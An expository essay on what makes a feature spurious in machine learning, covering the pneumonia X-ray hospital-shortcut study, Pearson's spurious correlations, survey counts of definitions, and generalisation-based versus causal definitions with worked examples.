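# What Makes a Feature Spurious, and Why Training Data Alone Cannot Tell

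## What a spurious feature is supposed to be, and why definitions differ

In machine learning, a spurious feature is a property of the input that helps a model predict the right answer on its training data, but that the model should not rely on. The usual example is grass in photographs of cows. A model trained to recognise cows may largely learn to recognise pasture instead, and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Researchers agree on many examples of spurious features, but much less on why a model should not rely on them.

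The error arises from supervised learning, the usual way of building such programs. A developer collects examples, such as photographs, and gives each one a label, which is the answer the model should give, such as "cow" or "camel". A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The standard procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error on the training examples, regardless of how the model reaches its answers. A feature, or cue, is any property of the input that the model can use, such as the animal's outline, the texture of its coat or the colour of the ground.

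To check that the model works beyond the examples it was trained on, the developer shuffles the collection before training and sets part of it aside as an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test set. The held-out examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, so inputs and labels occur together with the same probabilities in both. Testing on them can reveal that a model has merely memorised its training examples, but not that it uses pasture to identify cows, because cows stand on pasture just as often in the held-out photographs as in the others.

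Problems arise when the test domain, the population of inputs on which people will use or judge the model, differs from the training distribution. Researchers call this a distribution shift, and they look for its effects with an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test set, whose examples come from a systematically different distribution. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, retell the cow story with training photographs that mostly show camels in deserts and cows in pastures. The resulting classifier tends to mistake a cow on yellow ground for a camel. Here the animal's shape is the core feature, the one the model should rely on. The rule "green ground means cow" is a shortcut because it does well on i.i.d. tests by using a spurious feature.

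If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, nothing in the examples favors identifying cows by their shape over identifying them by the grass. As Bell and Wang note, infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and developers have limited control over which one the training procedure finds. Which one it finds depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into a model or training method that favor some rules over others that fit equally well.

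### A pneumonia detector and its hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network at Indiana University. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, holding out a fifth of the patients at each for testing. They used all the Indiana images as an external test of these models.

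The share of images labelled "pneumonia" differed greatly between the hospitals: 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. Mount Sinai's share was higher partly because most of its images came from portable scanners, which staff use on inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. It was also higher because the software that read Mount Sinai's reports included cases where the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

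Accuracy means little with rates like these, since a model that never reported pneumonia would be right 99% of the time at Indiana. The study's main measure is therefore the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images reached 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals and 0.815 at Indiana.

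The same model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's test images alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. Knowing the hospital doesn't help rank patients within a single hospital, so the much higher score on the combined images most likely reflects the model's ability to tell the two hospitals apart and give Mount Sinai's patients generally higher scores. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the combined images. On this reading, the model did no worse at Indiana than within Mount Sinai, and its score fell because telling the two hospitals apart no longer helped.

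Zech and colleagues then trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was correct for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. Heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that contribute most to a network's output, highlighted the corners. In some images they highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, and which often appeared in a way specific to the site. But the network could identify the hospital without the token. When the researchers divided each image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough on their own to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

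Later accounts tend to conflate these results. Bell and Wang, and also Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, write as though the pneumonia detector itself had been shown to use the token. But the heatmaps came from the network that identified the hospital, and the study does not establish which marks the detector used. The best evidence that the detector exploited the hospital at all comes from an experiment in which the researchers drew 10,000 patients from each of the two training hospitals, held the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

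| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from the same two hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When disease rates were equal across hospitals, the model did about as well on the external test as on the internal one. The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the model did on the internal test, but none of the gain carried over to Indiana. It is less certain that training on unequal rates made the model worse at Indiana, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the 95% confidence interval for the lowest external score (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the one for the model trained on equal rates (0.645 to 0.819).

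So what is wrong with such a model? Bell and Wang list four complaints one could make:

- it uses a feature that has nothing to do with the task;
- it fails to generalise to other patients and hospitals;
- it reaches its answer in a way no physician would;
- its mistakes could hurt patients.

All four complaints seem to apply to the metal token, which is why the case looks so clear, but they don't always occur together. If the developers had meant the model only for NIH and Mount Sinai, and pneumonia rates there had stayed the same, the first complaint would still apply but the second would not. Zech and colleagues describe a cue that reverses the usual worry about generalisation. X-rays of a collapsed lung often show a chest tube, because the tube is the treatment. A model that looks for tubes may generalise well, since hospitals everywhere use them, yet miss a collapsed lung in an emergency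 patient who hasn't been treated.

### From Pearson's ratios to shortcuts

The word "spurious" came into this from statistics, where it began with a narrow meaning. Pearson, in *Mathematical Contributions to the Theory of Evolution*, a paper read to the Royal Society in February 1897, considered what biologists called indices, ratios of two measurements on the same or different organs. Take three quantities *x*, *y* and *z* with no correlation between any two of them. The ratios *x/z* and *y/z* will correlate all the same, because *z* sits under both: when *z* happens to be large, both ratios come out small. If *v* stands for each quantity's standard deviation divided by its mean, and these are small, the correlation between the ratios is approximately

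$$\rho \approx \frac{v_z^2}{\sqrt{(v_x^2+v_z^2)(v_y^2+v_z^2)}}$$

which comes to 0.5 when all three quantities vary equally. G. Udny Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, works through the derivation and illustrates it with three bones of the human skeleton. Even if one groups the measurements in threes entirely at random, the ratios to a common bone correlate. Pearson's charge against a researcher who had published a correlation of this sort, as Brett (2004) quotes it, was that part of it was "solely due to his arithmetic".

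Pearson also used the word for a different fault, one much closer to the X-ray case. *Pearson's Shock*, a slide by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, reproduces a passage in which Pearson says that a mixture of unlike groups will show a correlation even if none of the groups does on its own. He thought that this correlation too "may properly be called spurious". Pooling images from different hospitals creates the same kind of correlation. A mark on every Mount Sinai image cannot separate that hospital's sick patients from its healthy ones, but it becomes a strong predictor of pneumonia when the NIH images are added.

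Aldrich (1995), in *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule*, credits Pearson and Yule with the main interpretations of correlation that their successors used for the next century. In 1954, the economist Herbert Simon gave the best-known formal treatment of the explicit link to causation. To judge whether a correlation between two variables is spurious, one introduces a third variable and checks whether the correlation persists or disappears. The result is conclusive only when combined with assumptions about which variables can cause which.

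Statisticians now generally call a correlation spurious when neither variable directly causes the other, whether the correlation arises by chance or because a third factor drives both. Such a correlation can still be useful for prediction. Bell and Wang give the example of the moon, whose phase governs both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Tides and moonlight therefore correlate, although changing the tide would not change the light. A model that predicted tides from night-time brightness might do reasonably well as long as the moon's phase continued to govern both.

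Machine-learning researchers kept the word and loosened it. Ye and colleagues cite the statistical meaning, but they also explain that features count as spurious because their correlations with the label tend to change when real-world data shift. Their formal definition calls a spurious attribute "non-predictive" of the label. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, object that a cue may correlate perfectly with the label and still be spurious, so the strength of the correlation cannot be what decides. They go by the task instead. Some features are relevant to solving it in the intended way, and a correlation between any other feature and the label is spurious. (They build on an earlier description by Robert Geirhos and colleagues of a shortcut as an unintended solution that still performs well on the training data.)

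Steinmann and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. With the same photographs, the lake in the background is spurious if the developer wants the model to go by the bird, but relevant if the developer wants it to go by habitat, in which case the bird's own features are spurious. They also complain that researchers have studied the same problem separately under several names, including "confounder" and "Clever Hans behaviour", after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was watching the questioner's face.

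### What 287 papers appeal to

Bell and Wang tried to count how often papers use "spurious" in each sense. They searched an academic database for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and kept the 713 papers that had at least one citation and a freely available text. From a random 200, they removed low-quality preprints and irrelevant papers (a "shortcut connection", for example, is a piece of network architecture), which left 49. They added 16 papers from the bibliographies, then both read all 65 and recorded why each paper treated a correlation as spurious. This reading produced the four categories used above as complaints about the X-ray model. With an assistant, they then applied the categories to the remaining 513 papers, of which 222 were relevant.

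Of the resulting 287 papers, 126 (44%) used generalisation as a criterion, meaning that a model should use correlations that hold on unseen data. Relevance to the task was a criterion in 104 (36%), harm in 80 (28%) and likeness to human reasoning in 53 (18%). Only 12 papers (4%) used a causal definition. The shares add up to more than 100% because some papers counted more than once.

These figures are better evidence of the reasons researchers give than of the definitions they hold. Many of the papers define the word only loosely, and Bell and Wang often had to rely on a paper's stated motivation. A researcher who mentions unfairness in an introduction may still define spurious features by their failure on new data. The search terms would also have missed work that mentions only confounders, where causal language is presumably more common. Even allowing generously for that, 4% is hard to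 reconcile with the idea that the field simply inherited the statistician's meaning.

Bell and Wang conclude more broadly that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what the developer or user intends or expects. Even generalisation, which looks like the most objective of the four grounds, requires someone to choose which distributions matter, because no correlation holds under all of them. Bell and Wang find that researchers rarely name the distributions they have in mind. Their argument is strong on the choice of standard, but it does not make every verdict a matter of opinion. Once a developer has named Indiana as the test domain, it is a question of fact whether a hospital's mark predicts pneumonia there, regardless of the developer's intentions.

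Attempts to state the standard more exactly have produced several positions, and they do not all give the same verdict on the metal token:

- A feature is spurious if it fails in the test domain. The token is then spurious for a model bound for Indiana, and perhaps acceptable for one that stays in the two training hospitals.
- A feature is spurious if it does not cause the label. The token is spurious everywhere, since moving it gives nobody pneumonia.
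- In language, every single word that predicts the label by itself is spurious, because the words around it can change what it means. This position has no direct counterpart for X-rays.
- People decide which features count, in which case one would ask a radiologist.
- The harm depends on what a model learns easily. The token matters if the network picks it up more readily than the signs of disease in the lung.

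Choosing among these definitions raises the question of whether spurious features are identifiable from training data, that is, whether any amount of it could single them out. If not, the developer needs side information, meaning anything beyond the labelled examples that helps show which features will still predict the label in the test domain. The X-ray researchers had side information because they knew which hospital each image came from and had a third hospital to test on. Whether a developer should always discard a spurious feature is a separate question, since the hospital's mark did help to rank patients at the two hospitals where the model trained.

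## The view that a feature is spurious if it fails in the test domain

The most common standard in Bell and Wang's count was generalisation. The most direct way to make it precise is to call a feature spurious if it predicts the label in training but not in the test domain. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, complain that researchers still lack a unified formal definition of a shortcut. They list this approach beside two others, one based on whether the feature causes the label and one on whether tiny deliberate changes to the input can overturn it.

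This view is attractive because a measurement can settle a dispute about whether a cue is spurious, as the images from Indiana did for the hospital cue. It also allows a cue to be spurious in one place and not in another, which seems right for a hospital's mark. It can even handle the chest tube if untreated emergency patients count as a separate test domain. And a test can reveal that a model relies on cues nobody would have suspected, such as image patterns too fine for people to notice.

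### Stars, moons and four classes of rule

The best-known statement of the view comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They sort the rules a model might follow into four classes, each lying inside the one before, and illustrate them with the task of telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons:

1. All rules, including useless ones, such as answering "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel. Pictures of moons contain white pixels too.
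2. Rules that get the training pictures right. Some of these fit accidents of the training set and fail on new pictures from the same distribution, which is called overfitting.
3. Rules that also get an i.i.d. test set right. Here one could go by shape, by position on the canvas, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars.
4. The intended rule, which goes on working in o.o.d. tests. Here that means going by shape.

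Shortcuts are the rules in the third class that fail o.o.d. tests.

To demonstrate a feature that fails in the test domain, Geirhos and colleagues made 4,000 training pictures, half of stars and half of moons, each 200 pixels square. They placed the stars at random in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. In the 2,000 test pictures, either shape could appear anywhere. A fully connected network, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, learned to tell the shapes apart by position. It classified 100% of the training pictures correctly but only 51.0% of the test pictures, about the same as guessing.

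They remark that the difference between the two rules is not something a network can "possibly infer from the training data". Shape and position agree on every training picture, so a world in which position determined the label could have produced the same 4,000 pictures.

They also trained a convolutional network, which scans the picture with small filters. This one averaged the filter responses over the whole canvas before answering, and it scored 100% on both sets. This doesn't contradict the remark, because averaging discards most information about position, so the designers had ruled out the shortcut before training began. The same design would have been a handicap if position had been the intended rule. The score also doesn't prove that the network relied on shape, since the test pictures varied only the position and a network that counted white pixels would have passed too. Geirhos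 and colleagues note that a test with random sizes would expose pixel counting.

Whether a rule counts as a shortcut therefore depends on which o.o.d. tests someone runs. Geirhos and colleagues partly accept this. They write that the choice of intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", though people often have clear expectations. They also say that a good o.o.d. test should have a clear shift and a well-defined intended solution, and that most current models should struggle with it. White noise, for instance, would be a shift from natural photographs, but it has no correct answer. The developer's intentions thus affect the choice of test, even though the result is a measurement.

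### Three formal versions

Other researchers have written the idea down as a condition on probability distributions, and their conditions are not equivalent. For Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, a feature *s* is spurious if it correlates with the label *y* in the training data but not in the test data. Writing *X* for the input, they factorise the training and test distributions as

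$$P_{tr}(X,y,s)=P_{tr}(X\mid s,y)\,P_{tr}(s\mid y)\,P_{tr}(y)$$

$$P_{te}(X,y,s)=P_{tr}(X\mid s,y)\,P_{te}(s)\,P_{tr}(y)$$

Only the middle factor changes. Cows are as common as before, and a cow on grass looks the way it always did, but in the test domain the chance of grass no longer depends on whether the animal is a cow. (Murali and colleagues go on to argue that some features of this kind do no harm, because the model finds them too hard to learn.)

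Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, split the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks. At deployment it carries none:

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp_{\text{train}} y \mid z_{\text{core}} \qquad\qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp_{\text{deploy}} y \mid z_{\text{core}}$$

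The upright sign means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "once we know".

This condition conflicts with Murali's over the stars and moons, although it looks like a refinement of it. Shape alone determines every label in that training set, so position adds nothing to it. Position is therefore not spurious by Tanaka's condition, even though it is what misled the network, but it is spurious by Murali's. The results are the opposite when an irrelevant feature's correlation with the class reverses in the test data. Tanaka and colleagues illustrate shortcut learning with a diagram of this case, in which the relevant feature still separates the classes perfectly. Their condition counts the irrelevant feature as spurious, because a perfect core feature leaves nothing for another feature to add. Murali's condition does not, because a reversed correlation is still a correlation.

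Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, measure the training data against an ideal distribution instead of a real test domain. To construct it, one takes every combination of the spurious variables, pairs each with each label, and gives all the pairs equal weight, so that cows stand in deserts as often as on pasture. The robust features *T* are then the most compressed summary of the input that keeps everything useful for predicting the label under this distribution, which statisticians call a minimal sufficient statistic. A learned summary *T′* contains spurious features if *T* does not fully determine it:

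$$H_{\text{ideal}}(T'(X)\mid T(X))>0$$

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of the uncertainty that remains. We can know that a picture shows a horse without knowing whether the background is a race track or a beach. Zhou and colleagues add an example from language. "Don't worry" and "Be calm" mean the same thing, but only the first contains a negation, so a sentence's meaning does not determine whether it contains one.

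They also prove that a model can learn spurious features when only the frequency of inputs changes and every input keeps its correct label. The risk comes from inputs that never appear in the training distribution, such as cows on beaches. If every input does appear there, the best summary in training is also the best under the ideal distribution.

Zhou and colleagues admit that nobody can sample from the ideal distribution in practice. A more basic difficulty is that writing the distribution down requires a list of the spurious variables, which the other two definitions were supposed to provide.

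### Shape, colour and the test domain

A numerical example shows how much these definitions differ. Suppose each picture has one of two equally common labels. Its shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain. Its colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in training and a fraction *q* of the time in the test domain. Shape and colour are independent given the label.

The best way to combine the two cues in training is to add up the evidence from each:

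$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid \text{shape},\text{colour})}{P(y=0\mid \text{shape},\text{colour})}=\pm\log\frac{0.75}{0.25}\pm\log\frac{0.85}{0.15}\approx\pm1.10\pm1.73$$

Each sign is plus if the cue points to label 1 and minus if it points to label 0. The colour term is always the larger, so colour decides the answer whenever the cues conflict, and in training it is right in 65% of those conflicts. The best rule on the training data therefore follows colour and never needs shape. It scores 85% in training and *q* in the test domain, while a rule that follows shape scores 75% in both. Colour is the better single cue only if *q* exceeds 0.75. (If *q* is below 0.25, a developer who knew about the reversal could also beat shape by answering against the colour.)

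Nothing has gone wrong with the training here. ERM, given unlimited data, ought to find precisely this rule. What the definitions make of colour depends on *q*:

| | *q* = 0.85 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score of the colour rule | 85% | 50% | 10% |
| Score of the shape rule | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Correlation of colour with the label | 0.7 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Geirhos and colleagues: does well on i.i.d. tests, fails on o.o.d. tests | not a shortcut | shortcut | shortcut |
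| Murali and colleagues: no correlation with the label at test time | not spurious | spurious | not spurious |
| Tanaka and colleagues: adds nothing to shape at deployment | not spurious | spurious | not spurious |
| Zhou and colleagues: not determined by the robust features under the ideal distribution | spurious | spurious | spurious |

All four agree only at 0.5, where colour has become noise. At 0.85 nothing has shifted, and colour is the best cue available. It is still spurious on Zhou's definition, because the ideal distribution does not depend on *q* and makes colour independent of the label by construction. This result depends entirely on someone having listed colour as the spurious variable. Listing shape instead would, by the same construction, make shape spurious and colour robust.

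The most awkward case is 0.1, where the colour rule gets nine pictures in ten wrong, the worst result in the table. Yet an informed observer can infer more about the label from colour in this case than in training. When shape and colour conflict, shape indicates the correct label 96% of the time, against 35% in training. Taken literally, Murali's condition and Tanaka's therefore both class colour as not spurious in the case where relying on it causes the most errors.

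*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tested a reversed cue of this sort by adding an artificial cue to clinical data and flipping its meaning in the test environment. When the cue was very strong, ordinary training produced a model that relied on it completely and did worse than chance. A comparison model that learned from the test environment also relied completely on the cue, and it did exceptionally well.

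A standard benchmark of coloured handwritten digits has the same structure. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes domains in which colour correlates with the label at +90%, +80% and −90%. The standard methods compared kept high accuracy in the two positive domains but did badly in the reversed one. Adding a domain at +70% left a wide gap. Adding one at −80% brought accuracy in the worst domain much closer to accuracy in the middle one, presumably because the methods could now learn from an example of the reversal.

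A simple fix is to compare scores instead of correlations. A cue is spurious for a test domain if the rule that does best in training when allowed to use the cue scores lower in that domain than the rule that does best in training without it. Colour is then spurious whenever *q* is below 0.75. This is sensible at 0.7, where colour still correlates with the label but following it lowers the score by five percentage points. The definition also avoids the opposite error of calling a cue spurious when it is still the best one to follow. Bell and Wang quote Martin Arjovsky and colleagues, who call a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in future "in the same manner" as in the past. On a strict reading, that would make colour spurious at 0.8, where following it is still best.

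### Every cue fails somewhere

The main objection to this approach is that it doesn't supply *q*, which the calculation took as given. The definition has no content until someone specifies which domains count. If a cue must hold in every possible distribution, then every cue is spurious, because one can always construct a distribution in which it fails. This includes shape, whose 75% was an assumption of the example. If a cue need only hold in the training distribution, then no cue that really predicts the label there is spurious.

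Bell and Wang compare this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which is roughly the result that no learning method beats the others on average across all possible problems. They also don't think that phrases such as "natural distribution shifts" and "real-world scenarios" settle which test domain is meant. A photograph classifier may still work in another city but fail on another continent, and either change could count as natural.

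The choice matters in practice for the field's own benchmarks. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) note that ERM often gets the best score on many popular o.o.d. benchmarks, and that models that do better on i.i.d. data generally do better on o.o.d. data too. Neither result is what we would expect if spurious cues were doing serious harm. They work out the conditions under which a shift can expose reliance on such cues, and find that most leading datasets probably fail to meet them. A model can therefore do well on these benchmarks while still depending on a cue that would lead to errors in another domain.

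An average score can hide a feature's failure even when the test data contain it. Suppose colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pictures in one group, which makes up nine tenths of the test domain, and in only 10% of the rest. The colour rule scores 77.5% overall and beats shape, so colour passes, even though the rule is wrong on 90% of the pictures in the smaller group. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the steady relation between i.i.d. and o.o.d. scores can be a product of such averaging. The paper introduces a method that searches o.o.d. test sets for coherent groups of examples on which the relation breaks down. Choosing a test domain therefore also requires choosing which groups within it to score separately.

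Defenders can reply that a model doesn't need to work in every conceivable domain, and that users can often describe a realistic family of domains. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) presents a procedure in which the user specifies which variables' distributions may change and which must stay fixed, then picks a proportion of the population. The procedure finds the subpopulation of that size on which the model performs worst. In heart medicine, as *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* explains, one might hold age, sex and family history fixed across hospitals but let statin prescribing vary.

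Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, think a bare proportion gives the user too little control, and let the user describe the change itself. Their example is a model that predicts a disease from a laboratory test and from whether a doctor ordered the test at all. The order is informative because doctors test sick patients more often than healthy ones, but another hospital may have a different policy. The model's original accuracy is 75%. They then work through how a consultation with medical experts might go:

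- If testing policy may change in any way, accuracy can fall to 16%. The experts would reject this case, because it describes a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.
- If the gap between sick and healthy patients may change only moderately, the worst accuracy is 50%. This time the hospital tests nobody, which is still hard to believe.
- If testing may only rise or fall in a similar way for all patients, and fall by at most 20%, the worst accuracy is 69%.

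The model and training data are the same throughout, but someone who saw only the first figure would call the test order a dangerous shortcut, while someone who saw only the last might find little to worry about.

Sometimes the family of domains follows from the subject itself, with much less guesswork. Tanaka and colleagues study models that predict which search algorithm will do best on a mathematical optimisation problem. Some of these algorithms use only the order of the values, so stretching the scale without changing that order cannot affect how they search. It should not affect a model that predicts their performance either. When Tanaka and colleagues stretched the test problems in this way, the model's R², the share of variation it explains, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to features that the stretching leaves unchanged scored 0.45 on both versions. Like colour with a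 low *q*, the larger set of features predicted better on familiar problems but worse on altered ones.

The reply gives the approach some content, but the family of domains still has to come from outside the labelled examples. It came from knowledge of how doctors order tests in one case and from the mathematics of the algorithms in the other. Thams and colleagues state that specifying plausible changes requires domain knowledge. Similarly, according to the scoping review, a developer needs expert knowledge to identify a hospital's watermark on heart recordings as a site-specific cue. "Spurious" then means "spurious in these domains", so two people who expect different changes can disagree about a cue without either being wrong about the data. Bell and Wang mention a proposal to have parties with different interests, including developers and intended users, define the tests.

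The size of the expected change matters as well as its kind. Thams and colleagues compare their full model with one that uses only the patient's age, which in their example is the sole cause of the disease. The age model's performance is the same under any testing policy. The full model does better over a wide range of testing rates and does worse only when testing drops substantially, much as colour remains the better cue until *q* falls below 0.75. So a developer who expects moderate changes has reason to keep a feature that does not cause the disease.

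## The view that a feature is spurious if it does not cause the label

In the example of the laboratory test, age causes the disease and the doctor's order for the test does not. On the causal view, the order is therefore spurious, whether or not hospitals change their testing policies. Unlike the previous view, this one doesn't require choosing a test domain to decide whether a feature is spurious. Colour in the last section's pictures would be spurious at every value of *q*, provided that recolouring a picture would not change its true label.

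### Arrows and interventions

A causal diagram has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Behind the arrows stand equations. Each variable *X*ᵢ is a function of its direct causes, called its parents (PAᵢ), and of some unexplained noise *U*ᵢ:

$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$$

An intervention sets one variable from outside, removing the arrows into that variable and leaving every other equation unchanged. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, use umbrellas to illustrate how intervening differs from observing. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them doesn't stop it. The number of storks in a European country is a reasonable predictor of its birth rate, but bringing in more storks would not raise it.

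On this view, a feature is spurious if changing it, with the rest of the input held fixed, would not change the label. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with praise. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, points out that replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not.

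Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this into a requirement on the model. Let *Z* be a property that should not affect the prediction, and let *X*(*z*) be the input we would have seen if *Z* had been *z* and all else had stayed the same. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if, for all values *z* and *z′*,

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

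A tester can approximate this by editing the text, for instance changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food", and checking that the predicted sentiment does not change.

The formula takes *Z* as given, so someone still has to decide what should not matter. Veitch and colleagues describe a model that predicts how many readers will vote a product review helpful. Perhaps its prediction should not depend on whether the review is favourable, but an enthusiastic customer may write a longer and more detailed review, which really is more helpful. Full invariance to sentiment would discard that information even though it is useful in every domain. They call the association between *Z* and the label "purely spurious" only when *Z* does not affect the label in this way, and leave other cases to the analyst's judgement.

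### Which comes first, the input or the label

Taken literally, the definition absurdly makes every feature of a chest X-ray spurious, because the disease affects the image and nothing in the image causes the disease. Moving the metal token does not cause pneumonia, and neither does painting a white patch onto the picture of a lung. Jiang and Veitch (2022) observe in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* that in such problems, a model restricted to the causes of the label has no features to use.

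In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) distinguish between predicting an effect from its cause and predicting a cause from its effect, which they call "anticausal". Recognising handwritten digits is anticausal, since a person first intends to write a 7 and the intention then produces the image. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) determines the causal direction by the order in which the data arose. The text of a review causes the label when readers vote on it after reading, but the label causes the text when a reviewer has already decided on two stars and writes to explain them. The direction is arguable in many cases. Eisenstein notes that one can think of a writer who had the label in mind, or of an annotator who had to read the text to find it.

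For anticausal problems, we can instead ask whether the feature would change if the label did. The patch on the lung would change and the token would not, so this test counts only the token as spurious, as we wanted.

The direction also determines which statistical check suits a model. Nobody observes the same X-ray as it would have looked from another hospital, so counterfactual invariance can't be checked directly. Veitch and colleagues derive consequences of it that ordinary data can show, as long as the data record *Z*:

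- If the label causes the input, the model's scores should be independent of *Z* among examples with the same label.
- If the input causes the label, and *Z* and the label are associated only because something else influences both, the scores should be independent of *Z* outright.

Applying the wrong check can reject a good model. In the X-ray study, pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH. A perfect detector passes the first check because its output for patients with the same diagnosis doesn't depend on the hospital. It fails the second check, which requires it to flag pneumonia equally often at both hospitals.

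Veitch and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. They changed "the" and "a" into forms such as "thexxxxx" according to a random variable *Z*, and selected reviews so that *Z* agreed with the review score 30% of the time. They trained a language model with a penalty for violating one of the two checks. The score comes before the text, so the first check should be the right one. With the penalty for that check, switching the altered spellings changed the predicted label in 1.4% of cases, with little loss of accuracy. The best result with the other penalty was 2.8%.

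In a second experiment, *Z* was the sentiment of the review, which agreed with the label 30% of the time in training and up to 80% in testing. A model trained to predict helpfulness without a penalty did worse than chance when agreement reached 80%. Models trained with the matching penalty lost less accuracy as agreement rose, but were somewhat less accurate under the training conditions. On a task where the label came first, training with the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than training with no penalty.

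However, asking whether the label causes the feature does not rule out every spurious feature. The order for a laboratory test is an effect of the disease, and a chest tube is an effect of a collapsed lung. Both meet this criterion, but each can mislead a model where doctors act differently. Distinguishing them from the patch on the lung requires knowing which causal links are likely to stay the same.

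### Why causes should hold up elsewhere

The argument that causal features travel well begins with the idea that a system consists of separate mechanisms. Schölkopf and colleagues write the joint distribution of all the variables as a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(X_i\mid \mathrm{PA}_i)$$

Each factor describes one mechanism, and changing one should not change the others. Under the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, small changes in the distribution usually affect only a few of these factors at once.

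Their example is weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature by the same physics in both countries, even if one has more of its stations on mountains. Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose that a high station is cold with probability 80% and a low one with probability 20%, and that 30% of stations are high in the first country and 60% in the second. A model that predicts cold from altitude can use the same rule in both. In the other direction, the chance that a cold station is high is 63% in the first country and 86% in the second:

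$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2}\approx0.63 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.6\times0.8}{0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.2}\approx0.86$$

Changing only the mechanism that decides where stations stand altered the whole backward relation, from effect to cause. A developer who has to predict the cause from the effect can still benefit from knowing the causal order. The 2012 paper recommends modelling how the cause produces the effect, which stays fixed, and then using Bayes' rule to combine that model with the new distribution of the cause.

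In language, how often things occur is more likely to change than what words mean. Eisenstein remarks that reviewers who dislike pizza are easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint.

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) restates a mathematical guarantee for causal predictors, then tests whether it helps in practice. The guarantee assumes that the features include every direct cause of the label, that the label responds to them in the same way everywhere, and that domains differ only through interventions on the features. Under these assumptions, the predictor built on the causal mechanism has the smallest possible worst-case error, however large the interventions. The guarantee covers only the worst case, and a predictor that uses other cues can do much better when the changes are mild.

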